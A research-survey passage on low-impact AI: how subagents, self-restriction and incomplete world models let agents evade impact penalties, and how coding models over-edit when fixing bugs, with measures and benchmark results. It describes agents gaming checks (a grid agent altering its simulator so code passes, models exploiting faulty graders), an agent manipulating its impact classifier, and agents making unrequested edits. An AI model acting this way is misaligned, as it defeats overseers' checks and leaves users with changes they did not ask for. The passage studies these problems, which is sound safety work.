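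A penalty on losses still works in the second column because the first robot must stay able to pursue the auxiliary goals. If it had to give its legs to the second robot, for example, it could no longer reach the red button and would be penalised. A penalty on gains is weaker. It was meant to stop the agent from gaining certain abilities, but once there is a subagent, it only stops those abilities from being used. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP, which was meant to limit power, much more than they undermine relative reachability. Inaction rollouts restore some restrictions to the stepwise baseline because they include what the second robot does while the first stands idle.

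The problem can arise without a second robot. Armstrong says this is because these penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower them by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past a forbidden button without a penalty, because it could no longer turn towards the button.

In reply to the earlier post, Turner called solving this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He later proposed dropping the separate auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for increasing its ability to do its own task. The agent's ability to reach a red button may not reflect its real power, but any increase in its ability to do its task will show up in a measure of that ability. In the Correction gridworld, the revised penalty stopped the agent from disabling its off switch at any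 λ above 0.125, whereas the original model-free version needed a λ above 1.

Armstrong found a way round this too. Suppose the agent programs its subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, but not if it is finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then both delay the agent by one turn, so they have the same value for the task and building incurs no penalty. Turner largely agreed that self-imposed restrictions were the underlying problem. The revision also gives up some of the original purpose, since breaking a vase doesn't in itself make the agent better at its task.

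Nayebi instead requires every subagent to inherit the five objectives of the agent that creates it, including the low-impact term. This is practical if creating a subagent is a distinct command that the designer can control, as it is in Nayebi's model, but harder if the agent can assemble one from whatever is nearby. Armstrong imagines the agent rolling a boulder onto the blue button. The boulder serves as a subagent, but it can't inherit objectives. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it.

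### What the agent's model leaves out

An agent computes its penalty from its own model of the world. If something is missing from that model, the agent can destroy it without increasing the penalty. Any model of the real world is incomplete, so some damage will always go unpenalised.

Nayebi's version of AUP can account for harms the agent is uncertain about, but not for harms its model leaves out. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 1 while the contents of a closed box are intact, and the agent assigns a 5% chance to the box containing something fragile. Crushing the box lowers the expected value of that goal by 0.05, so the agent incurs a small penalty. If its model leaves out the possibility that the box contains something, the penalty is zero.

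Naiff and Goel reply that the model doesn't have to represent everything people care about, because important changes usually affect other things as well. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would disrupt many things they do care about. A measure that includes the Moon's position therefore gives those things some protection too. This works better for large disasters than for small ones, because a broken heirloom has few effects that a measure would detect unless it included the heirloom.

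The agent's model can also change as it learns. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and comes to see private blasphemy, which once seemed very serious, as trivial. An agent that replaces its concepts with better ones might similarly stop counting a change that people still consider major. The agent also has a reason to distort its model, since believing that its actions have little impact lowers its penalty.

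They suggest waiting until a system has a good model of the world, then training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact. Training the classifier wouldn't alter the model, so the measure of impact wouldn't drift for that reason. But they warn that the system might learn to manipulate the classifier. In 2023 they knew of little research on changing concepts or tampering in low-impact agents, and thought these problems mattered as much as the choice of baseline or measure.

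### Small changes that add up

An agent can do serious harm through many small changes if the reward for each one exceeds its penalty. Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline ignores everything the agent did before its latest action. Suppose an agent takes fish from a lake one at a time, and the population will die out if it falls below 100. Without rollouts, the agent is penalised for each fish it takes, but not for the collapse.

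A better design solves much of this problem for a single agent. If the rollouts are accurate, the agent is penalised for the collapse when it makes the catch that takes the population below 100, so it has a reason to stop just before that catch. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty at every step counts the whole loss.

Neither solution works for a large group of agents. Suppose 100 boats fish the lake, each run by its own agent, and any 60 of them can wipe out the fish. If one agent does nothing, the other 99 still destroy the population. The collapse is part of every agent's baseline, so none of them is penalised for it. Turner's thesis describes a future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and resources until humanity has effectively lost control. He uses this scenario to illustrate the alignment problem, not a flaw in AUP, and thinks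 it unlikely to happen exactly as described. But it shows how a serious loss might occur without any single system causing it.

A natural remedy is to measure impact against a shared baseline in which all the agents do nothing. The collapse would then count as a deviation, but someone would have to identify all the agents and divide the penalty among them. A company could do this for its own agents, but it would be much harder across competing companies.

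Nayebi addresses gradual loss of control over a single agent with a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer has assigned to it, plus or minus some random noise. The agent may not choose an action that is expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. Nayebi proves that if the agent commits no other safety violation, the probability that the meter exceeds a level *x* within *T* rounds is at most

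exp(−x² / 2T)

This is a weak guarantee over long periods. For a level of 0.5 and 100 rounds, the limit is 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing. The meter is useful mainly because it keeps a running total of small losses, which a step-by-step penalty would not track. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead controls the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but according to the paper, this is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

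### Stronger planners

The experiments described so far used fairly weak agents in simulations. A penalised agent looks for plans with a high task reward and a low measured impact. A stronger planner considers more plans, including some that do serious harm despite a low measured impact. A weak agent may therefore behave well only because it failed to find those plans. For instance, no robot in the gridworld experiments could have built a subagent.

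*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. It studies agents that maximise a fixed objective based only on outcomes, and gives conditions under which random behaviour is safe but highly competent behaviour is catastrophic. In one example, a coding agent manages the software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. An agent acting at random would be unlikely even to get a change accepted. A highly capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

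They prove that, under their conditions, a safe objective must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

*D* grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and *p* is the highest of these averages. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to cover roughly 1/*p* alternatives. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs about a million times as much information as a single safe outcome would.

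This result doesn't directly rule out a penalty based on inaction. The theorem's model assumes that the designer fixes the objective with no information about the particular environment except what can be inferred from the designer's preferences. An inaction baseline depends on what would happen in that environment if the agent did nothing, so the environment supplies much of the information that the designer would otherwise have to provide. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of others. Impact penalties assume the opposite, that outcomes close to the default are usually tolerable.

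Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective containing very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent is limited in how far it can depart from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment. This is similar to an impact penalty, but it limits changes to the policy rather than the policy's effects. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it, so the designer faces much the same difficulty as in choosing λ.

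A more capable agent can also detect delayed damage that a weaker one would miss, and Lindner and colleagues advise against limiting its ability to predict. They argue that the penalty has to become more intelligent along with the agent. But a stronger agent can evade some penalties without building anything. Naiff and Goel point out that it may have so many options that it can change the world drastically and still be able to reach all the states that a reachability penalty protects. They list as an open question whether existing measures fail for a sufficiently capable agent. Turner says his thesis offers no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

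### Which objections a better formula could answer

The stepwise baseline lets an idle builder escape the penalty, and it also causes much of the accumulation by a single agent. An agent can restrict itself to evade any penalty based on what it could do, including AUP with carefully chosen goals. According to Armstrong's table, a designer could avoid the subagent problem by penalising changes in features of the world, with inaction from the start as the baseline. But this would bring back offsetting, and the penalty would again depend on a list of features.

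Value-blindness and missing features affect every impact penalty, because any penalty has to weight some differences more than others and can count only the differences that the agent's model represents. Many agents can also cause harm together if each agent's penalty measures only the difference that agent makes. Under any fixed formula, a stronger planner might find harmful plans that carry a low penalty. A better formula may leave fewer such plans, but tests on weak agents can't show that none remain.

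Some of these general objections are more urgent than others. Even a very simple agent can make a small but harmful change or break something its designer forgot to include in the penalty, while building a subagent or finding an obscure flaw in a formula takes considerable ability.

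## Defining a needless change in a language model's edits

To penalise a language model's edits when it repairs a program, a designer has to choose a baseline and a measure of deviation from it, as with a robot's impact penalty. The natural baseline is the original program, which the model returns unchanged if it does nothing, and the deviation is the size of the edit. The same scheme would work for correcting an essay, but most of the research has been about code, which comes with tests that show whether a repair worked.

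### What the new setting gains and loses

For robots, much of the difficulty was in choosing a baseline. The sushi moved along its belt whatever the agent did, so the starting state differed from the result of doing nothing. A program doesn't change until someone edits it, so its starting state is the result of doing nothing. The designer therefore doesn't have to model what inaction would lead to, and a computer can compare the original and edited files exactly in a fraction of a second.

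An edit penalty gives a model no incentive to interfere as long as nobody else is changing the text. A model that returns the text unchanged has made an edit of size zero, the smallest possible, so the penalty passes the formal test for interference. But if colleagues edit the same files while an agent works on them, an agent penalised for every difference from the starting state could reduce its penalty by deleting their work.

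Offsetting mostly disappears too, for a different reason. The agent that rescued the vase received its 50 points at once and kept them after putting the vase back. A model that repairs a program is rewarded only if the finished program passes the tests, so undoing the fix would lose the reward. The offsetting that remains is useful. If a model adds a print statement to find a bug, deleting it before finishing makes the edit smaller, much as the agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop should close it.

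The designer loses any connection between the penalty and what the program does. In Python, `open(path, "r")` opens a file for reading, while `open(path, "w")` erases its contents. Changing `"r"` to `"w"` is a one-token edit. Renaming a variable throughout a long function changes dozens of tokens and usually has no effect when the program runs. An edit penalty therefore discourages the renaming far more than the change that erases the file, just as the chemical plant's penalty favoured poison over oxygen.

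Reachability wouldn't be a better measure here. Most programmers use version control, which stores every earlier version of a file, so a single command can undo any edit. With γ = 0.99, unreachability would be 0.01 for both a one-token fix and a complete rewrite. However, larger edits do take more effort to review. Zhu and colleagues point out that reviewers must work out what changed, whether it is safe and how it relates to the original code, even when every test passes. This effort is a better reason for measuring size than any link between size and damage.

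### Four measures on one function

Suppose a function should count the exam scores that reach a pass mark:

```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    passes = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score > cutoff:
            passes += 1
    return passes
```

A score equal to the cutoff should count, so `>` should be `>=`. A model can fix the bug by changing that one token. It could also return this:

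```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    if scores is None:
        return 0
    passing = []
    for score in scores:
        try:
            value = float(score)
        except ValueError:
            continue
        if value >= cutoff:
            passing.append(value)
    return len(passing)
```

Both versions give the right count for any ordinary list of scores. The second keeps only the first line and the `for` line, and its other ten lines are new.

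*QiMeng-PRepair* measures edits in lines. Its edit cost is the smallest number of line insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the answer, relative to the length of the original:

edit cost = line edits ÷ lines in the original

The original has six lines, so the one-token fix costs 1/6 = 0.17 and the rewrite costs 10/6 = 1.67.

Zhu and colleagues count tokens instead, which in their measure are the keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks of the code. They divide the number of token edits by the length of the longer version to get a distance *d*, then subtract the distance that the smallest known fix requires:

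excess edit distance = d(answer, original) − d(minimal fix, original)

The original function's body has 18 tokens, and the minimal fix changes one of them. The rewrite's body has 44 tokens, of which 10 match the original in the right order and 34 need an edit. The excess edit distance is therefore 34/44 − 1/18 = 0.72 for the rewrite and 0 for the minimal fix.

Excess edit distance subtracts the minimal fix, so it doesn't penalise the model for changes the task requires. This is an improvement on the older penalties, which counted those changes too. But the designer has to know the minimal fix in advance, and a real user's bug report doesn't include it. Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct Python functions from an existing benchmark, BigCodeBench, and put one or two small bugs into each, so that the minimal fix is to reverse them. In half of the tasks, that fix changes a single token.

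Neither distance reflects how hard the new code is to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity. Under the scoring in Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, each loop, condition or error handler adds 1 point, plus 1 more for every level of nesting around it. The original function scores 1 for the loop and 2 for the condition inside it, a total of 3. The rewrite scores 1 for its opening check, 1 for the loop, and 2 each for the error handler and the condition inside the loop, a total of 6. The rewrite therefore adds 3 points, while the one-token fix adds none.

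The last measure, fix_p@k, combines size with correctness. An answer qualifies if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the known fix. If *c* out of *n* sampled answers qualify, then

fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. This is the probability that at least one of *k* answers drawn from the sample qualifies. Suppose a model produces 20 answers, of which 12 are the one-token fix, 6 are the rewrite and 2 fail the tests. Its Pass@1 is 18/20, or 90%, while fix₁@1 is 12/20, or 60%. With *k* = 5 the figure rises to 99.6%, which almost hides the habit of rewriting. A user who sees only one answer should care about *k* = 1.

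| Measure | One-token fix | Ten-line rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Line-level edit cost | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| Excess edit distance (tokens) | 0 | 0.72 |
| Added cognitive complexity | 0 | 3 |
| Edit cost relative to the minimal fix | 1 | 10 |
| Qualifies for fix₂@k | yes | no |

Like unreachability, some of these measures are insensitive to magnitude. Excess edit distance cannot exceed 1, because the distance is a share of the longer version. If the rewrite were ten times as long and still had only 10 tokens in common with the original, its score would rise from 0.72 to just 0.92. A model that has already rewritten a function is therefore penalised little for adding more, like an agent under relative reachability that has already broken several vases. With fix₂@k, a three-line edit and a three-hundred-line edit to this function both fail. The line-level edit cost, by contrast, grows in proportion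 to the edit, with no upper limit.

Dividing by program length causes a different distortion, which *QiMeng-PRepair* acknowledges. Changing 1 line out of 3 has the same edit cost as changing 10 out of 30, though the second gives a reviewer more to read. The length cancels out in fix_p@k because the measure compares two edits to the same program. But fix_p@k allows more surplus lines for larger fixes. At *p* = 2, it allows one surplus line for a one-line fix and twenty for a twenty-line fix.

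### Lines, tokens or something else

The two papers disagree about whether to measure edits in lines or tokens. *QiMeng-PRepair* argues for lines because developers review code line by line, and because replacing `a = b` with `a = c` changes one token in three but the entire meaning of the statement. Zhu and colleagues prefer tokens because the bugs they study are so small that a line is a coarse unit. In practice the choice seems to matter little. When *QiMeng-PRepair* recomputed fix₁@1 on its Verilog tasks with tokens, all eight combinations of model and method kept their order. Zhu and colleagues found that their measure correlated at about 0.91 with both a line-based measure and one based on the program's syntax tree.

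A measure of general similarity is a worse choice. CodeBLEU, a common score for generated code, gives a higher score to long runs of matching text. Zhu and colleagues found pairs of correct repairs in which one model fixed the bug and renamed some variables, while another rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewritten version as the smaller edit because the renaming interrupted many runs of matching text. It sometimes scored a model's repair as smaller than the known minimal fix.

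Both papers remove comments and formatting before they compare programs, so that a model isn't penalised for changing the spacing. But this also means a model could delete every comment in a function without penalty, which a maintainer who relied on those comments would count as a side effect.

### Checking the measures against people's judgement

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their measures match developers' judgments. They showed three people with five to ten years of experience the same 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed its tests. The annotators didn't know which models had written the patches or how the measures had scored them, and the researchers balanced the order within pairs. For each pair, the annotators chose the patch that was easier to review and the one that preserved the original more faithfully.

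| Question | Excess edit distance agrees with majority | Added cognitive complexity agrees with majority | All three annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to review | 94.8% | 72.7% | 77 of 100 pairs |
| More faithful | 96.9% | 69.2% | 89 of 100 pairs |

The agreement figures exclude pairs on which the annotators reached no majority or judged the patches equal. Guessing would give about 50%, so excess edit distance did very well and added complexity moderately well. The result for ease of review is more informative, because a longer patch could have been easier to understand, whereas a patch that preserves more of the original almost by definition has a smaller edit distance. However, the study was small, the annotators were acquaintances of the researchers, and the functions were short, averaging about ten executable lines.

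Zhu and colleagues had one annotator inspect 100 correct repairs with a high excess edit distance, because choosing the better of two patches doesn't show whether the worse one contains needless changes. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and couldn't decide on 4. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% were over-edited (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%).

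So about one large edit in six was a legitimate repair that differed from the known one. A penalty based on excess edit distance would discourage those repairs too. That may be acceptable for bugs that researchers inserted themselves, where a tiny fix always exists, but less so for real bugs, some of which have several reasonable fixes of very different sizes.

### Reverting each piece of a patch

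A different approach asks what each part of an edit does. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, split a patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They revert one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the task's tests. If a test now fails, the unit is needed, and if they all still pass, it is unneeded. The score for the whole patch is

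necessity precision = needed units ÷ all units

In one example, the call `parse_date("")` should return nothing but raises an error. An agent submits a patch with four units: a check on the input's type, the actual fix, a renamed variable and a debug logging line. Only reverting the fix makes the test fail, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

This definition doesn't require a known minimal fix, so researchers can use it on real repositories. It also doesn't penalise a large fix if the task needs one. A score of 1 means that removing any single unit makes at least one test fail, a property that software engineers call 1-minimality. A 1-minimal patch isn't necessarily the smallest possible one, but finding the smallest could require testing every combination of candidate edits, whereas checking 1-minimality takes one test run per unit.

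Necessity precision depends heavily on how the researchers divide the patch. Goel and colleagues merge blocks that have at most one unchanged line between them. In the exam-score function, only the `for` line separates the two changed blocks of the rewrite, so the whole rewrite is a single unit, and reverting it brings the bug back. The ten-line rewrite therefore has a necessity precision of 1, the same as the one-token fix, even though its handling of missing lists and invalid scores has nothing to do with the bug.

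*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) avoids this with a finer version of the idea. It searches through subsets of the edited lines for the smallest one that still fixes the bug, then divides its size by the total number of edited lines. To allow for harmless variation, it gives credit for up to a set number of lines beyond the known fix. With a tolerance of two lines, the rewrite could score at most 3/10. Unlike reverting units, however, this method needs a known fix for each bug.

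Testing units one at a time can also misclassify changes that interact. Suppose a patch adds two separate checks, and either one would stop a crash. The tests still pass after removing either check alone, so both appear unneeded, although the program needs one of them. Now suppose a model renames a function for no reason, which changes two distant parts of a file. Reverting only one of those changes breaks the program, so both appear needed.

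### What tests cannot see

A code unit can matter even if no test depends on it. To estimate how often this happens, Goel and colleagues applied their method to the human-written patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python coding tasks. For 434 of the 1,317 code units in these patches (33%), reverting the unit did not change the test results. A third of the code in accepted fixes is unlikely to be pointless, so many of these units presumably matter in ways the tests don't check.

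They then had a language model write short scripts, called probes, that run the changed code on further inputs and print the results. They ran each probe on the full patch, on the patch without the unit and on the developer's version. As a check, they probed 112 units from agents' patches that the tests had already shown to be needed, and the probes detected a change in behaviour in every case. Among 3,559 units from agents' patches that had appeared unneeded:

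| What the probes found | Share of units |
|---|---|
| The developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| The developer's version behaves like the patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or the developer's version matches neither | 8.5% |
| Removing the unit changes nothing | 11.5% |

Units in the first row do something the developer also did, so Goel and colleagues reclassify them as needed. A designer relying only on the tests would have wrongly penalised an agent for more than a third of these units. The second row comes closest to the original idea of a side effect, because the agent changed the program's behaviour in a way that neither the tests nor the developer's fix required.

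After reclassification, only 3% of the developers' own units remain unneeded. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because the probes compare each patch with the developer's version, so any developer unit that affects behaviour at all automatically counts as needed. The choice of criterion reverses the comparison on these tasks, with agents ahead of developers on the tests alone and behind once the probes are included.

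Tests and probes cannot show whether a new comment is helpful, whether a variable has a better name or whether a reviewer would welcome an extra check. Goel and colleagues have prepared a study in which people would label individual units, but they haven't yet collected the labels. Meanwhile, they checked how well their verdicts identify code in functions that the developer never touched. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the verdict from the tests scored 0.718 and the size of the unit scored 0.478.

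This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' strong results for edit size. Their annotators compared two repairs of the same small bug, and the longer repair usually contained something unnecessary. In a repository, a large unit may be the main part of the fix, while a small one may be a stray change elsewhere. Size therefore works well for ranking answers to one small problem but poorly for finding the needless parts of a large patch. Prose has no equivalent of the tests, so a designer would have to rely on size or human judgement.

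### How this differs from a KL penalty

GRPO's penalty on drift from a reference model, which is also common in other language-model training, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, the training objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

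where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The baseline here is another model's probabilities. The user's original program is part of the prompt, but the formula never compares it with the answer.

Suppose the reference model repairs the exam-score function with the one-token fix 30% of the time and with the rewrite 70% of the time. Three possible models after training would compare as follows:

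| Model after training | One-token fix | Rewrite | KL divergence | Average excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always rewrites | 0% | 100% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Mostly makes the small fix | 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The model that still rewrites the function 70% of the time was trained without a KL penalty. The model that has mostly stopped over-editing had the largest penalty, more than twice that of the model that always rewrites. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies models that exploit faulty graders, points out that a KL penalty limits how far a model's behaviour moves but not in which direction. The penalty can keep a bad behaviour rare if the reference model rarely shows it. By the same reasoning, a KL penalty would help prevent over-editing only if the reference model seldom over-edited.

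Reference models often over-edit. Before training Qwen3-4B, a small model, in minimal editing, Zhu and colleagues found that its correct repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.089 on programs with a single bug. If that model is the reference, its KL divergence is zero by definition, despite those excess edits. When *QiMeng-PRepair* trained models for correctness alone, their edits grew even though a KL term was active throughout. The term's coefficient was only 0.001, so this is weak evidence about what a stronger one would do. But a stronger term could at best have kept the models editing as they did before that training.

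*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty somewhat closer to an impact penalty. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions. The paper argues for comparing how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, which takes account of where the actions lead. The baseline is still the behaviour of a reference policy, so if that policy always walks through the vase, an agent that does the same incurs no penalty.

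## How much language models over-edit

Many language models over-edit heavily when they fix small bugs in single functions. When working in whole repositories, agents also write longer patches than developers, but most of the extra length is tests and documentation, and most of their code is necessary.

### Small bugs in single functions

In one task that Zhu and colleagues built, a function contains an off-by-one error. A one-line change fixes it and passes all five tests. GPT-5.4's version passed the same tests, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The researchers gave this function to 20 frontier models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

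The next table gives results for some of the models on all 400 functions, with extended reasoning turned off.

| Model | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
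| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |

Opus 4.7 fixed more of the functions than GPT-5.5 with less than a quarter of the excess editing, so correct repairs don't require large rewrites. But even Opus 4.7 changed more than it had to. The minimal fixes have an average edit distance of 0.017. Opus 4.7's typical repair was about five times that, and GPT-5.5's was about 18 times.

These averages combine many small repairs with some very large ones. On a larger set of 2,000 buggy programs, five frontier models produced 8,195 repairs that passed the tests. About a third were no larger than the known fix, and another 17% had an excess of at most 0.1. A quarter had an excess above 0.3, and 6.5% reached 0.5 or more.

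*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found similar differences between models, even though its prompts asked for minimal edits. Its precision score is roughly the share of edited lines that were needed to fix a bug. On 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed the tests about 76% of the time, but precision was 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On a smaller set with longer bugs, some of them in files from real repositories, precision was 61% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Opus 4.7. Claude Code, an agent, reached only about 50% precision on a sample of the single-line bugs, even though it could run the tests and read the error messages.

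The benchmark probably overstates how often models over-edit. A line that tries to fix a bug and fails lowers precision just as a needless line does. The single-line set also excludes the 1,838 easy programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly.

Larger models don't reliably make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extended reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's excess from 0.33 to 0.39. It left GPT-5.5's excess at 0.299 but raised its added complexity from 0.79 to 1.02. DeepSeek V3.2 improved slightly on both measures with extended reasoning.

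### What the large repairs contain

Models over-edited most when the bug was in a slice, a list index or a condition. A slice such as `x[1:5]` selects part of a list, and the bug shifts one end of it by one position. Slice bugs had the highest excess, 0.353, even though models fixed 87% of them, a higher share than for any other type that often led to rewrites. Difficulty therefore doesn't seem to cause the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a wrong index or condition can look like a sign that the whole function lacks proper checks, so the model strengthens the function instead of correcting one token.

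They also sorted the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 into types. A repair can belong to several.

| Type of change | Share of large repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation: broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | Handling JSON, strings, lists and single values when only one check for numeric data was wrong |
| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
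| Contract drift: different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array to a file instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion: unrequested extras | 23.6% | Adding an average line, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Dependency fallback: backup resources | 3.2% | Adding a fixed list of common words in case the usual list is missing |

Contract drift is closest to what the earlier literature meant by a side effect. A program that reads the file one line at a time will fail on the JSON array, even though the repaired function passes its tests. Contract drift is also fairly common in small edits, appearing in 18% of passing repairs whose excess was above zero but no more than 0.1, compared with 36% of the largest repairs. A penalty on size does little to discourage it in those small edits.

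GPT-5.5 designed these categories and assigned the labels, and it had also written 213 of the 530 repairs. When its repairs are excluded, the share with defensive generalisation falls from 64% to 53%, and data-flow rewrites become the most common type. When five models independently labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed well on every category except contract drift. They agreed only moderately on that category, so its figures are the least certain.

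### Training for correctness alone

Training is one likely cause of over-editing. *QiMeng-PRepair* tracked how edits grew during training that rewarded only correctness. It also tested two small Qwen models before and after that training on separate sets of buggy programs. In the next table, fix₁@1 is the share of answers that were both correct and no larger than the known fix.

| Model and language | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | fix₁@1 before | fix₁@1 after |
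|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 53.8% | 80.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 86.3% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 47.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 45.9% | 47.9% | 34.1% | 18.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 57.4% | 68.4% | 36.7% | 8.5% |

Training raised Pass@1 in every case. But for the larger model on Verilog, the share of correct repairs that were minimal fell from 64% to 12%. For the smaller model on Python, correct repairs rose by 27 percentage points and minimal correct repairs by less than 1, so almost all of the improvement came from larger repairs.

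The experiment shows that a reward for correctness alone can cause over-editing. It doesn't show that this is why GPT-5.5 over-edits, since a frontier model goes through many other kinds of training. The contrast with Opus 4.7 suggests that a model can become very good at repairs without learning to over-edit.

### Whole repositories

Agents that work on whole repositories also write large patches. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 repair systems with human developers on SWE-bench Verified. The median system's successful patches contained 122% more changes than the developers' patches and had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Systems that revise their work repeatedly or read a lot of surrounding code tended to write larger patches.

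Goel and colleagues looked at what the extra changes were. They analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the comparison with developers depends on which lines count:

| Lines counted | Median model's lines relative to the developer's |
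|---|---|
| All lines | 2.33 times |
| All lines outside test files | 1.09 times |
| Code only | 0.86 times |

The first comparison includes both the fix and the tests an agent writes, but only the fix a developer writes, because SWE-bench stores developers' tests separately from their fixes. The figure from Luo and colleagues may have the same problem.

Goel and colleagues counted all edits to tests as extra, along with any other unit of the patch that wasn't needed to pass the task's tests. Tests made up 61% of these extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. Many of the tests were useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. Many maintainers would want the agents' tests, though a user who wanted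 only a quick fix might find them unnecessary.

Judging by the task's tests, the agents' code was also at least as necessary as the developers', with an average necessity precision of 0.887 compared with 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models did better than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash did worse. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add features, code made up 58% of the extra edits, but the necessity precision of agents and developers was again close, at 0.797 and 0.785.

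### The code nobody needed

On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. This average weights every patch equally, and a patch with only one code unit always scores 1, because reverting that unit brings the bug back. If every unit is weighted equally instead, about 26% of the agents' code units were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'. Both shares are much higher than the per-patch averages, but the agents' share is still lower than the developers'.

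In Goel and colleagues' probes, 89% of the unneeded units of code changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error, so a reviewer can't skip them. The unneeded code resembles the defensive code in the single-function repairs and seems to have a similar origin. Agents wrote 83% of it while making the fix and only 4% while exploring or debugging, so very little of it is forgotten debugging code.

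Agents score slightly lower than developers, 0.925 to 0.970, if units that behave like the developer's version count as needed. If any change in behaviour counts as needed, agents again score slightly higher, 0.978 to 0.970. The average gap is less than 5 percentage points under all three criteria.

The models differ much more from one another in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23.

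Newer models don't clearly do better. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, as successive versions of Claude Opus illustrate:

| Model | DeepSWE tasks solved | Necessity precision for code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 0.808 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 0.790 |

The negative correlation between success and necessity remained when the researchers compared models on the same tasks, though it weakened from −0.59 to −0.52. This comparison controls for task difficulty, since stronger models also solve harder tasks, which might need messier patches. There was no such correlation on SWE-bench Verified.

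### Why the two pictures differ

The results from single functions and from whole repositories are compatible because the studies compare different things. Every bug that Zhu and colleagues planted can be fixed in one or two lines, so ten extra lines make a repair several times too large. A repository task usually needs more code, and Goel and colleagues compared each patch with a developer's patch, which is often not minimal either.

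Necessity precision also misses rewrites of a whole block around a small fix, although edit distance detects them. But these rewrites can't add much code overall, because the median model changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developers did.

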